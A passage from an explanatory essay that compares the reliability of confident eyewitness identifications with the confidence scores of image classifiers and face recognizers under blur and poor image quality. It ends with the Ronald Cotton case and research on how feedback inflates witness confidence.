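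Seventeen is also a small number. By chance alone it might have been 10 or 27, which would put the number of innocent suspects between two and five. Hennepin County's single filler choice is not enough to estimate an error rate. Still, two police studies and 15 experiments point to roughly the same accuracy for witnesses who were certain, and the Houston witnesses did not see the robbers under ideal conditions. Most of the robbers carried a weapon, and most of the identifications were of someone of another race.

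### Why certainty might survive a poor view

In an example from Wixted and Wells, 37 percent of culprits match the witness's memory well enough for a high-confidence identification, but only 2 percent of innocent people do. If half the suspects are guilty, highly confident witnesses are right 37 times out of 39, or 95 percent of the time, because innocent people rarely match that well. Weaker matches, which lead to low-confidence identifications, come from 13 percent of culprits and 9 percent of innocent people, so unsure witnesses are right only 59 percent of the time.

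A poor view weakens the match between the culprit's face and the witness's memory, bringing it closer to the match a stranger's face would produce. If witnesses kept the same standard for "certain", just as many innocent people would meet it but fewer culprits would, so certain witnesses would be wrong more often. Semmler and colleagues' shifting-standard explanation, known as the likelihood-ratio account, is that witnesses raise the standard instead. Most culprits would then no longer meet it, but hardly any innocent people would either, so certainty would become rare but stay accurate.

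Rearranging the likelihood-ratio formula for equal bell curves gives the standard itself. If a witness says "certain" only when the match is k times as likely to come from the culprit as from an innocent person, the match must be at least

x = ln(k) / d′ + d′ / 2

standard deviations above the average for innocent faces. For k = 20, a witness whose discriminability, d′, is only 0.5 needs a match of 6.2, which practically no face will ever reach. An ideal witness with so weak a memory would never be certain of anyone.

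The formula also implies that when k = 1, where a face is as likely to be the culprit's as a stranger's, the required match is d′/2, which falls as memory gets worse. So after a poor view, witnesses should become readier to pick somebody with low confidence and more reluctant to say they are certain, whereas a recognizer with one fixed threshold makes neither adjustment.

Many experiments fit this account. Palmer and colleagues showed people a stranger for 5 or 90 seconds and tested them immediately or a week later. The short look and the delay both made identifications less accurate overall, but the most confident witnesses were equally accurate in every condition. Wixted and Wells report the same pattern for witnesses who saw a weapon, for identifications of someone of another race, and for delays of up to nine months.

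### Ten feet to 210 feet

In the largest test that varied distance, Ayala, Smith and Wells showed 6,230 people a culprit at one of five simulated distances, from 10 to 210 feet (3 to 64 metres). Each person then viewed a six-person lineup and gave an immediate confidence rating. They ran the experiment to find out whether a witness's words help show if an identification is correct, but Wixted and Mickes used the data to test the likelihood-ratio account. The table covers witnesses whose confidence was at least 90 out of 100. Its last column gives the share of all confident choices that were correct, counting filler choices as mistakes, and is the product of the second and third columns.

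| Simulated distance | Confident choices that fell on a suspect | Chosen suspects who were guilty | Confident choices that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 60 feet | 88% | 98% | about 86% |
| 110 and 160 feet | 73% | 96% | about 70% |
| 210 feet | just over half | 89% | about half |

Certainty did become rare with distance. At 10 feet, more than 400 participants, a third of the total, identified a suspect with high confidence, but at 210 feet only 33 did, fewer than 3 percent. The fitted standards also changed as the account implies they should, with people setting a lower standard for picking anyone and a higher one for being certain as distance increased. Wixted and Mickes conclude that high-confidence identifications remain accurate over a wide range of conditions, with some loss of accuracy at the extreme.

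The loss of accuracy looks larger when measured by errors. About one chosen suspect in 50 was innocent at the two shortest distances, one in 25 at the middle distances, and one in nine at 210 feet. People adjusted for the poor view, but not enough.

The last column is more worrying for anyone who hopes to apply the finding to machines. At 210 feet, confident witnesses recognized the right person only about half the time. Police could still trust most of the suspect identifications, because most of the witnesses who made mistakes picked fillers. A face search has no fillers, so it would be wrong to expect the 89 percent from a machine that adjusted its confidence exactly as these witnesses did.

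Wixted and Wells mention an earlier experiment that is closer to what a face recognizer does. Lampinen and colleagues showed people one face at a time, without a lineup, and asked whether they had seen it before. Wixted and Wells estimate that highly confident answers were less than 90 percent accurate at every viewing distance and about 70 percent accurate at the longest. They caution that, unlike in a police lineup, each participant made 16 such decisions.

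### When memory is very weak

Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) found a much sharper decline. They assigned 3,762 people to simulated distances of 3, 10 or 20 metres. At 3 metres, d′ was 1.58, about 121 people identified a suspect with high confidence, and 97 percent of the suspects they chose were guilty. At 20 metres, d′ was 0.29, which is close to guessing. Only about 19 people identified a suspect with high confidence, and 63 percent of the suspects they chose were guilty.

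Wixted and Mickes, who took these numbers from the published tables and graphs, reply that the important result is how few people were certain. With only 19 identifications, they say, a handful of careless participants could ruin the accuracy figure. But the 19 leaves out most of the people who were confidently wrong, which weakens their reply. About seven of the 19 are estimated choices of an innocent suspect, calculated by dividing the number of choices in target-absent lineups by six. So roughly 40 people at 20 metres must have made a confident choice from a lineup that did not contain the culprit. By the same calculation, only about 20 did so at 3 metres, in a group of similar size.

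If people had raised their standard for certainty, the number of confident false choices should have fallen with distance, but it seems to have doubled. In the data from Ayala, Smith and Wells, by comparison, about 20 people made such a choice at 210 feet, slightly fewer than the average of 27 across all five distances. The results of the two experiments therefore conflict on whether people adjust their standard at all when the view is bad, as well as on how accurate a few very confident people are.

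Giacona and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the Houston lineups by viewing conditions. When at most one of seven estimator variables was poor, 87 percent of high-confidence choices were of the suspect rather than a filler, compared with 71 percent when two or more were poor. The researchers concluded that a poor view makes even highly confident witnesses less accurate.

Wixted and Mickes answer that a court needs a different percentage, the share of chosen suspects who are guilty. The laboratory witnesses in the first two rows of the table had nearly the same percentages as the Houston witnesses, 88 and 73, and their suspect-identification accuracy was 98 and 96 percent. Dividing the Houston filler choices by five gives a somewhat less favourable result. By that estimate, about 3 percent of the chosen suspects were innocent after a good view and 8 percent after a poor one, and these are upper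 estimates if the lineups were fair. Both sides are therefore partly right, since confident witnesses with a poor view were probably less accurate, but most were still correct.

The least favourable results come from Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. The 1,055 participants (842 children aged 5 to 13 and 213 adults) wore virtual-reality headsets that showed two men stealing a woman's bags in a park. The thieves' faces were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds, and each participant then viewed a fair six-person lineup for each thief.

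Memory was poor in every group, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66, and the longer exposure made no significant difference. At the highest confidence level, children's suspect-identification accuracy was about 56 percent overall, about 70 percent for those aged 9 to 13, and barely above chance for the younger ones. The adults made only eight of their 426 decisions with the highest confidence, and all eight were wrong choices.

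Moore and colleagues conclude that high confidence did not indicate high accuracy, which is fair for the children. Those aged 5 to 8 gave the highest confidence rating in about a third of their decisions, but those decisions were not accurate, and the children evidently did not adjust their confidence for their weak memories. The adults used the highest rating in fewer than 4 percent of their decisions, as the likelihood-ratio account predicts, and eight choices are too few to estimate accuracy. The headset may also have made the thieves harder to see than they would have been in a real park, since its picture was less sharp than ordinary video of the same nominal resolution.

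Both sides cite Nyman and colleagues, who used live people as targets. In a 2019 study with 1,588 participants aged 6 to 77, the link between confidence and accuracy held for every age group up to 40 metres. Beyond that, participants were hardly ever highly confident. A 2025 study with 1,325 participants added poor light and face coverings, and under some of these conditions highly confident participants were no longer highly accurate.

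Part of the dispute is over what counts as "remarkably accurate", the phrase Wixted and Wells used. Moore and colleagues take it to mean at least 95 percent, so they would count 91 percent as an exception. But results of 63 or 56 percent are failures by any standard, and both come from people with very weak memories. Mickes and Wixted had accepted in earlier work that confidence must stop being a guide at some low level of discriminability, but nobody has established what that level is.

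Even if somebody did, a detective could not use it directly, because d′ describes a group of witnesses and nobody can measure it for one person who saw one crime. Wixted and Mickes reply that real witnesses, unlike paid volunteers, can say that they did not get a good look, and that the police may then not show them a lineup at all. This is plausible and might explain why d′ was higher in Houston than in the laboratory. But it means that witnesses and police screen out the worst views before the confidence statement, a step that an automated face search may not include.

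### One witness, one case

Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence to diagnose the accuracy of an individual*, accept that very confident witnesses are highly accurate on average under pristine conditions. But they object that this average can mislead a court, which has to judge a single identification. If 1,000 witnesses are certain and 970 are right, the group might consist of 900 with a 99 percent chance of being right and 100 with a 79 percent chance. If the witness in court is one of those 100, the chance that the suspect is innocent is 21 percent rather than 3 percent.

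Confident identifications are probably less accurate in some groups than in others. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, cite research in which people who are generally poor at recognizing faces were only about 60 percent accurate when they were completely confident. It also found that fast identifications were more trustworthy than slow ones.

All statistical evidence has this difficulty, and the sensible response is to use whatever else is known to place the witness in a narrower group. Wixted and Mickes recommend this themselves. They say courts should consider how quickly a witness decided and what words the witness used, and they deny claiming that confidence overrides everything else. But Sauer and colleagues add that the police and the courts often cannot find out whether a lineup was fair. Mock witnesses can test whether the suspect fits the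 description better than the fillers do, but not whether he resembles the culprit in some way the witness never described.

Wixted and Wells also show how the average accuracy of confident identifications can change between the police station and the courtroom. Suppose witnesses identify 10,000 suspects with high confidence, and 98 percent of those suspects are guilty. If 97 percent of the 9,800 guilty suspects plead guilty, 294 of them go to trial. If all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial, they make up 40 percent of the defendants at trial. With milder assumptions, including that prosecutors more often drop cases against the innocent, Wixted and Wells put the accuracy of these identifications at trial at 96 percent. Nobody knows which assumptions are closer to the truth, so a juror can't infer the chance that the defendant is guilty from the 98 percent accuracy at the lineup.

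### What the exoneration files contain

Those who favor relying on a witness's initial confidence often cite wrongful convictions in which, they say, the witness was certain at trial but had been unsure at the first lineup. They argue that the mistake was to ignore this early doubt. In a 2019 New York trial, Wixted testified that records of the first test existed in 91 such cases and that the witness had not been confident in any of them.

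Berkowitz and colleagues, including Brandon Garrett, who compiled those records, dispute this account. Garrett had examined 250 DNA exonerations, of which 190 involved a mistaken eyewitness, and obtained trial records for 161 of those. In 34 of the 161, witnesses testified that they had at first been uncertain. In 64, a witness had earlier picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 15, witnesses said they had never seen the culprit's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems, and the three groups together make up the 91 cases.

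In the other 70 cases, the files do not show how confident the witness was at first. Most police departments did not record initial confidence in the 1980s and 1990s, and only four of the 161 cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure. Even the 34 admissions of doubt are memories that witnesses reported at trial, long after the event. Wixted and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in no such case was a witness both mistaken and highly confident at the first test. The files cannot support that claim, because some witnesses in these 70 cases may have been sure from the start.

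In 2025, Wixted and Mickes made the more careful claim that high-confidence errors on a first test have rarely been documented. That is true, but first tests were rarely documented at all. The exonerations show that many early warning signs were ignored, but they don't provide an estimate of how often a witness who was certain at first was wrong. The case for the 97 percent therefore has to rest on the experiments and the two police studies.

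Berkowitz and colleagues also question whether the first lineup is the first test of a witness's memory. In 321 of the 703 exonerations in a national registry that involved a mistaken witness, the innocent person became a suspect through the witness's description, an earlier acquaintance with the witness or an informal sighting in the street. A witness who has already seen the suspect's picture in a newspaper may be remembering that picture, even when they make an immediate and certain identification from a fair, blind lineup.

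### How often the conditions are met

Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, used a nationally representative survey of 619 US law enforcement agencies from late 2011 to examine how many police departments follow the five practices. About 84 percent of agencies warned witnesses that the culprit might be absent, and 69 percent allowed only one suspect in a photo lineup. Departments documented the witness's confidence in an identification about 76 percent of the time, but used double-blind administration only about 31 percent of the time.

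Since a lineup has to meet every condition to be pristine, no more than about 31 percent of lineups could have qualified. If departments adopted each practice independently of the others, only about 14 percent would have met these four conditions, and that estimate doesn't account for whether the lineup was fair. Several states have since required blind administration, so practice has probably improved, but the survey shows that a court could not assume pristine conditions without checking.

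Wixted and Wells claim that confidence is highly informative when conditions are pristine. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, warn against concluding that it is informative only then. In one experiment, suspect-identification accuracy was 93 percent whether or not the researchers warned witnesses that the culprit might be absent. In another, a lineup administrator who knew the suspect's identity steered witnesses towards that person. The witnesses who then picked an innocent suspect were less confident than usual, so their confidence still gave some indication of the error.

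Mickes and colleagues therefore recommend that jurors consider a witness's initial confidence even when the police broke a rule, because it is a better indicator of accuracy than a checklist of procedures. They also point out that the checklist changes. A few years earlier, many researchers would have required police to show the photographs one at a time, but few insist on that now.

Confidence can remain useful in an imperfect procedure, but the same level of confidence indicates lower accuracy. In a *showup*, where the police present the suspect alone, confident witnesses are still more accurate than hesitant ones. According to Wixted and Mickes, their accuracy is about 80 percent, compared with about 95 percent for a pristine lineup. A detective who applied the lineup figure to a confident showup identification would expect about one identified suspect in 20 to be innocent, when the true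 figure is about one in five.

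## Whether a neural network's confidence falls when its input gets worse

Among witnesses whose certainty remained a reliable sign of accuracy after a poor view, few were certain. A neural network's confidence could be trusted in the same way if it fell at least as fast as the network's accuracy when the pictures got worse. In ordinary image classifiers, confidence usually falls too slowly, although newer networks do much better than those of the 2010s. Face recognizers are harder to judge because a bad photograph usually lowers their match scores, but two bad photographs of different people can score very high when compared.

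### How training produces overconfidence

Engineers call the raw numbers that a classifier computes for its labels *logits*. The softmax formula turns the logits z into percentages:

p(label i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

During training, engineers show the network labelled pictures and adjust it to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one picture is −ln p(correct label). Suppose a photograph of Anna produces logits of 2 for Anna, 1 for Ben and 0 for Carla. The network's confidence in Anna is then 66.5 percent and the loss is 0.41. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 86.7 percent and lowers the loss to 0.14, but the network's answer is still Anna. Once a network labels its training pictures correctly, training can keep reducing the loss just by making the logits larger.

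Cross-entropy doesn't reward overconfidence as such. Take a group of pictures with two possible labels, where the network is right in a share a of cases and always has confidence q. The average loss is

−a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals a. The trouble is that a large network can get almost every training picture right, so a is close to 1 and training pushes the confidence towards 100 percent. If the network then gets 80 percent of new pictures right, the best confidence for those would be 80 percent, but the training pictures contain almost no errors from which it could learn this.

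*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that a 110-layer network trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error of 16.5 percentage points. A five-layer network of a type from the 1990s made more mistakes, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. Late in training, the loss on pictures outside the training set rose while the share of wrong answers kept falling, so the network was becoming more accurate but less well calibrated.

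### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found that a very simple repair, *temperature scaling*, removed most of the error. It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled photographs that the network did not train on.
2. Run the network on them and record the logits.
3. Find the one number T, the *temperature*, that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these photographs when every logit is divided by T.
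4. Divide the logits of all later photographs by the same T before applying softmax.

Suppose the network typically produces logits of 4, 2 and 0 on the photographs set aside. Its confidence is 87 percent, but it is right only 67 percent of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 67 percent. The labels stay in the same order, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change.

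For the 110-layer network, this one number cut the expected calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error fell from 5.5 to 1.9.

But the engineers fitted T to the photographs they had set aside. If blurred photographs later produce the same logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the network is right about only 45 percent of them, it will still report 67 percent confidence. Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence but does not adjust for the quality of each photograph.

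### Newer networks

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues reported a different result in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). They compared many families of image classifiers and found that the most recent were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small filters that earlier networks slide across a picture to detect local patterns. Neither model size nor the amount of training data fully explained the improvement, so they concluded that architecture mattered a great deal.

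*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current networks tend to be underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, uses convolutions, so a lack of convolutions can't be the whole explanation. Training methods probably contribute. With *label smoothing*, for example, engineers train the network to give the correct label 90 percent of the probability instead of 100, so training doesn't keep enlarging the logits indefinitely.

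Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with captions, and they classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each label. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that these models are not well calibrated without adjustment, but that temperature scaling consistently helps, even when the temperature is fitted on one kind of picture and tested on another. That is more encouraging than the earlier results for ordinary classifiers, although this method still applies the same temperature to clear and blurred pictures.

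### When the pictures get worse

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) presents the standard test of whether confidence falls as accuracy falls. Ovadia and colleagues damaged ordinary test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. They measured accuracy and calibration at each level for networks using several methods of estimating confidence.

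Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the damage increased. Networks that were well calibrated on clean photographs were not always well calibrated on damaged ones, and temperature scaling lost much of its benefit. The best results came from *ensembles*, in which engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their outputs.

Researchers still use the same design. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) measured expected calibration error on two sets of photographs at rising levels of corruption, and its training method had a lower error than most competing methods at every level. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained 420 networks to find out which methods improve calibration when images differ in ways that occur in real use, rather than through artificial damage.

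One explanation for the overconfidence is that networks rely on fine visual detail. Blur and similar changes mostly affect this detail, which a network may have learned to use as a shortcut to very confident answers, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025). The paper proposes filtering out some of the detail during training, while blocking any change to the network that would worsen its calibration on familiar pictures.

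*Beyond Overconfidence* found that older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as pictures became more damaged. Current networks started out underconfident and became well calibrated or slightly overconfident, except ConvNeXt, which remained underconfident even on badly damaged pictures. The current networks therefore had a lower calibration error on damaged pictures than on clean ones.

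This is weaker than the adjustment a careful witness makes, though it looks similar. Suppose a network is 70 percent confident on clean pictures and right on 80 percent of them, and 62 percent confident on damaged pictures and right on 60 percent of them. Its accuracy has fallen by 20 points and its confidence by only 8, yet its calibration gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2 because it was underconfident on the clean pictures. Current networks do move towards overconfidence as pictures get worse, though much less than older ones, so their confidence still falls more slowly than their accuracy.

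The witness findings, however, concern the most confident answers, and these averages can hide errors among them. To repeat the witness test, a researcher would count the answers above a high confidence threshold at each degree of damage and check whether they become rarer and whether they stay correct. Two studies of face recognition come close to this.

### One poor photograph

Blur mostly lowers the scores of true matches. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) tested three openly available recognizers (ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace) on a large set of police-style photographs. They used each person's most recent photograph to search a database of older ones, and recorded the highest score for the right person and the highest for anyone else.

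With clear photographs, the two sets of scores were very far apart, with a discriminability (d′) of about 6 to 10, depending on the recognizer and the group of people. In the experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, witnesses who saw a culprit from 3 metres away had a d′ of 1.58.

Bhatta and colleagues then blurred the probe photographs or reduced their resolution, leaving the database unchanged. The wrong-person scores hardly moved, while the right-person scores fell towards them. When the probes were reduced from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 10 percent of searches for women. With strong blur, it did so in over 1 percent. AdaFace and MagFace showed the same pattern, although their developers designed the training to take image quality into account.

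Everyone in this experiment was in the database, so each of these errors was also a miss. The right person's score had dropped below somebody else's. Police searches usually have no threshold, so after a miss like this the investigator sees the wrong person's face at the top of the list.

A strict threshold would stop most of these errors. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) tested one on ten copies of the AdaFace network, each trained from a different starting point. They searched for 2,123 people in databases that contained them and in databases that did not, as in target-present and target-absent lineups. The table shows the results for a database of 12,926 people with two photographs each. The fixed threshold is the one that worked best for clear photographs, and the adjusted threshold is set at each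 quality level to make the two kinds of error equally common.

| Probe photograph | Fixed threshold (0.495): accepted if in database | Fixed threshold: accepted if not in database | Adjusted threshold | Adjusted: accepted if in database | Adjusted: accepted if not in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | under 0.05% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
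| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | under 0.05% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

With the fixed threshold, the recognizer behaved like a careful witness. High scores became very rare as the photographs got worse, and almost none came from photographs of people who were not in the database. When the person was in the database and the score passed the threshold, the top candidate was always correct.

Those rare high scores remained useful because the wrong-person scores fell too, at least at the top of their range. If half the people sought are in the database and the photographs are clear, the fixed threshold accepts about 500 people who are in it for every outsider. At the lowest resolution the ratio is at least 18 to 1, though the published figures are too rounded to show how much higher it is. If the threshold had still accepted 0.2 percent of outsiders, the ratio would have dropped to 4.5 to 1.

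Most operators would probably lower the threshold of a system that misses 99 percent of the people it is looking for. The right-hand columns show the errors that result. At the lowest resolution, the system with the adjusted threshold accepts a match for more than a third of the people who are not in the database. When the person is in the database and the system accepts a match, it returns the right face only 66 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the database. With equal numbers of people in and out of the database, only about half of all accepted matches would be correct.

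Pangelinan and colleagues artificially damaged good photographs, all of Black men, and every copy of the recognizer had the same design and training data. Real surveillance images combine blur with shadows, odd angles and partly hidden faces. The exact percentages will therefore not apply to a police system, but police will probably still have to choose between missing nearly everyone and accepting many false matches.

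### Pose, age and video

Awkward face angles also cause misses. The best system for searching mugshots misses about one person in 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). When the same system compares self-service kiosk pictures with visa photographs, it misses about one in 30, partly because people at a kiosk do not always face the camera.

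Ageing lowers the score of a true match even when both photographs are excellent, according to slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Checking image quality therefore won't reveal the problem. According to more recent NIST slides, most of the remaining errors in good systems come from very poor images, ageing over many years, children's faces and injuries.

Geradts also measured how many true matches the commercial forensic system missed on the same computer-generated faces. With the threshold set separately for each type of image to keep the false match rate at 1 in 1,000, the system missed 13.2 percent of true matches in good-quality everyday scenes, 17.1 percent in surveillance stills and 44 percent in video. Because the threshold changed with the image type, these results don't show how many false matches a fixed threshold would have let through.

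In all these cases the reference photographs were good, or the tests held the false match rate constant. Under those conditions, a poor image mainly causes misses.

### Two poor photographs

The danger is greater when both photographs are poor. Shi and Jain (2019), in *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, took one good photograph of each person in a well-known collection and damaged it with blur, noise or a patch that hid part of the face. As the damage increased, the similarity between the damaged photograph and the original fell towards 0, while the similarity between damaged photographs of different people rose towards 1, the highest possible value.

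The same thing happened with naturally poor images. Shi and Jain looked for the highest-scoring pairs of different people in a more difficult collection, and every pair consisted of two low-quality photographs. So the recognizer gave some of its highest scores to pictures that showed hardly any of the face. They note that a person shown a completely corrupted image might say they could not identify anyone.

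Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, damaged a tenth of a set of 10,000 faces and ran a program that groups faces with similar vectors. The unrecognizable faces formed one cluster, more than a hundred times larger than any real person's, although one would expect a face that has lost its detail to end up somewhere between the people it might be. The cluster included blurred, dark and partly covered faces that looked nothing like one another.

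In effect, the network treats all unrecognizable faces as the same person. This explains both kinds of error, since the network places a blurred face far from a clear photograph of the same person and close to a blurred photograph of a stranger. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same cluster in a network trained on high-resolution faces. Training the network to move difficult faces away from the cluster improved recognition.

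A recent result in *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that wrong-person scores can still rise with blur. The researchers blurred web photographs and video frames, then compared each one with the average vector of the right person and of the most similar wrong person. Under heavy blur, the average similarity to the right person fell from 0.63 to 0.49, and the lead over the nearest wrong person shrank from 0.34 to 0.08. Subtracting the lead from the right-person similarity shows that similarity to the nearest wrong person rose from about 0.30 to 0.40.

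Bhatta and colleagues saw no such rise, probably because their reference photographs were all clear, whereas web and video collections contain many poor-quality images that blurred faces resemble.

Real databases contain poor photographs too. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, and staff confronted or searched customers after wrong matches. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a poor photograph in a database can match a poor photograph of someone else, and that Rite Aid's low-quality images probably contributed to its many false matches.

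Some defects may also cause false matches by themselves. The earlier NIST slides include anecdotal evidence that some recognizers produce false matches from saturated images, in which very bright areas have lost their detail.

### Giving a recognizer a sense of its own view

Shi and Jain tried to build the missing information into the recognizer. For each feature of a face, their network outputs an estimate μ and also a variance σ², which is large when the picture leaves that feature unclear. The score for two faces is then, apart from a constant,

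s = −½ Σ [ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) + ln(σ₁² + σ₂²) ],

where the sum runs over all the features. The first term gives less weight to differences in unclear features. The second lowers the score whenever the features are unclear, however similar the estimates are.

If two faces agree exactly on one feature and both pictures are clear, with variances that add up to 0.02, the feature contributes about +1.96 to the score. If both pictures are blurred and the variances add up to 2, it contributes −0.35. A comparison by angle alone would treat the two cases as equally good matches. Using the variances is close to what witnesses do according to the likelihood-ratio account, which is to give the same resemblance less weight after a poor view. This works only if the network estimates the variances well.

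Deng and colleagues used the cluster of unrecognizable faces as a warning. They measured how far a face's vector f lies from the centre of the cluster, f_UI:

e = 1 − f_UI · f.

If either face falls below a chosen limit, the system answers "unsure" instead of "same" or "different". On a standard test, this reduced missed true matches by 58 percent at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, with every "unsure" counted as a non-match. Screening out the worst images removes many of the highest-scoring false matches, so the system can use a lower match threshold for the rest.

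Other systems judge image quality separately. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023) tested algorithms that look for specific defects, such as a face turned away from the camera, and all had some success. Geradts added the quality of both images to the formula that converts scores into likelihood ratios. For one recognizer on video, this lowered the log-likelihood-ratio cost from 0.44 to 0.26, a large improvement, but it did not reduce the differences between ancestry groups.

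A quality estimate has the same weakness as the recognizer, because it also has to work on bad pictures. Tu and colleagues trained a network to predict, from a single picture, how far the right person would be ahead of the nearest wrong one. On unaltered pictures, the predicted lead averaged 0.47 and the true lead 0.34. Under heavy blur, the predicted lead fell to 0.25, but the true lead fell further, to 0.08, so the prediction was about three times the true value. The rank correlation between the predicted and true leads also dropped, from 0.66 to 0.40.

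Developers' tests of such estimates also have a gap. In its slides, NIST recommends judging a quality algorithm by how well it predicts low scores for true matches. It leaves out scores from comparisons of different people because those also depend on biology (two sisters can look alike in perfect photographs). An algorithm that passes this test is good at predicting misses, but it may be much less useful to a detective who already has a high score and wants to know whether the match is false.

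Sometimes the software gives no score because it finds no face in the image, which resembles a witness saying that they never saw the face. In Geradts's tests, the commercial system at its default setting failed to find a face in 22 percent of the images, mostly surveillance stills and video in which the face was small. Changing one setting reduced this to 3.3 percent. The default therefore screened out many of the hardest images, but an operator who wants more results can switch most of that screening off, and nobody can tell from the scores that this has happened.

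The argument from witnesses to machines holds only if a recognizer's score behaves like a witness's confidence, or if engineers can make it do so. The score does behave that way when the operator compares one poor photograph with a database of clear ones and keeps a strict threshold, because blur moves the photograph's vector away from those of everyone in the database. But the network has not detected that the view was bad. When the reference photograph is also bad, the same process can produce a very high score for the wrong person.

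A witness's confidence already reflects some knowledge of how well they saw the face. Engineers can partly add this to a neural network's confidence, through training or a separate estimate of image quality, but the evidence that these corrections work on the worst images is weak. Before relying on a high score, an overseer would have to find out whether the system makes such a correction, and how often its highest scores were right on images as poor as the one in the case.

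## How confidence rises without any gain in accuracy

A witness's confidence is useful to an overseer only if whatever raises it also makes the identification more likely to be right. *Contamination* is anything that changes confidence without adding evidence about the match. It can make a hesitant witness certain, and it can make a recognizer look reliable at a confidence threshold where it is not. The five pristine conditions are meant largely to prevent contamination in witnesses.

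### The identification of Ronald Cotton

In July 1984 a man broke into Jennifer Thompson's apartment in North Carolina and raped her. Thompson (2000) recalled in *I Was Certain, but I Was Wrong* that she studied his face during the attack so that she could identify him later. She helped the police make a composite picture, and a restaurant manager who saw it gave the name of an employee, Ronald Cotton.

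Detectives showed Thompson six photographs and told her that the attacker might not be among them. She quickly ruled out four and hesitated over the other two. After nearly five minutes she said, "I think this is the guy." According to *The American Prospect*, a detective asked whether she only thought so, and she answered, "It's him." Another asked if she was sure, and she said, "Positive." She then asked how she had done, and a detective told her she had done great. In Frontline's interview *Jennifer Thompson*, she recalled the police adding, "We thought this might be the one."

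If this account is right, Thompson went from "I think" to "positive" before anyone praised her. The detectives' two questions contained no information about the attacker's face. Yet an officer who wrote down only her last answer would have recorded an immediate, highly confident identification.

Days later she viewed a live lineup of seven men in which Cotton was the only suspect. She hesitated between two of them and, according to the news site The Appeal, told the detective that Cotton looked "the most like" her attacker. When the detective asked if she was certain, she said yes. He then told her she had picked the same man as before, which she described to Frontline as a huge relief. Because she had already seen Cotton's photograph, the second choice was not an independent test of her memory of the attacker, even though it seemed to confirm the first.

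At the trial in January 1985, Thompson pointed to Cotton in court, and he received a life sentence. The man who raped her had raped a second woman that night. The second woman had picked a filler at the lineup, and Cotton won a retrial because the jury did not hear about her choice. At the retrial in 1987, his lawyers brought in Bobby Poole, a prisoner who, according to another inmate, had admitted to both rapes. Thompson looked at Poole and said she had never seen him. The jury, which did not hear the evidence against Poole, convicted Cotton again. In 1995 a DNA test linked Poole to the second rape, and he confessed to both.

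When Thompson publicly described the photo session in 2000, she knew she had been wrong and was campaigning against convictions based on a single witness. She still wrote of her first choice, "I was completely confident. I was sure." Wixted and Wells cite this as an example of how later events can replace a witness's memory of having been unsure.

The National Academies guide describes a similar change in the case of Uriah Courtney. The victim of a sexual assault told police that Courtney's photograph was "most similar" to her attacker, but that she was not sure and her confidence was 60 percent. At trial she said she was sure and would never forget his face. Courtney spent eight years in prison before DNA from the victim's clothing excluded him.

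We can't tell from these cases which event raised a witness's confidence. In Thompson's case it might have been the questions, the praise, the second lineup or the months of preparing to testify. Seeing a suspect twice may matter less than one would expect. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* describes two experiments in which witnesses were, on the whole, less confident at a second lineup than at the first. The detective's remarks afterwards are a more likely cause, and psychologists have tested the effects of such remarks many times.

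### One sentence of feedback

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed volunteers a lineup that did not contain the culprit, so everyone who picked somebody was wrong. They then told some volunteers, "Good, you identified the suspect," told others that the suspect was a different lineup member, and told the rest nothing. Within minutes they asked all of them how confident they had been when they made the identification. Volunteers who had heard the praise remembered being more confident than those who had heard nothing, and those told the suspect was someone else remembered being less confident. Praise also led volunteers to remember getting a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention to his face.

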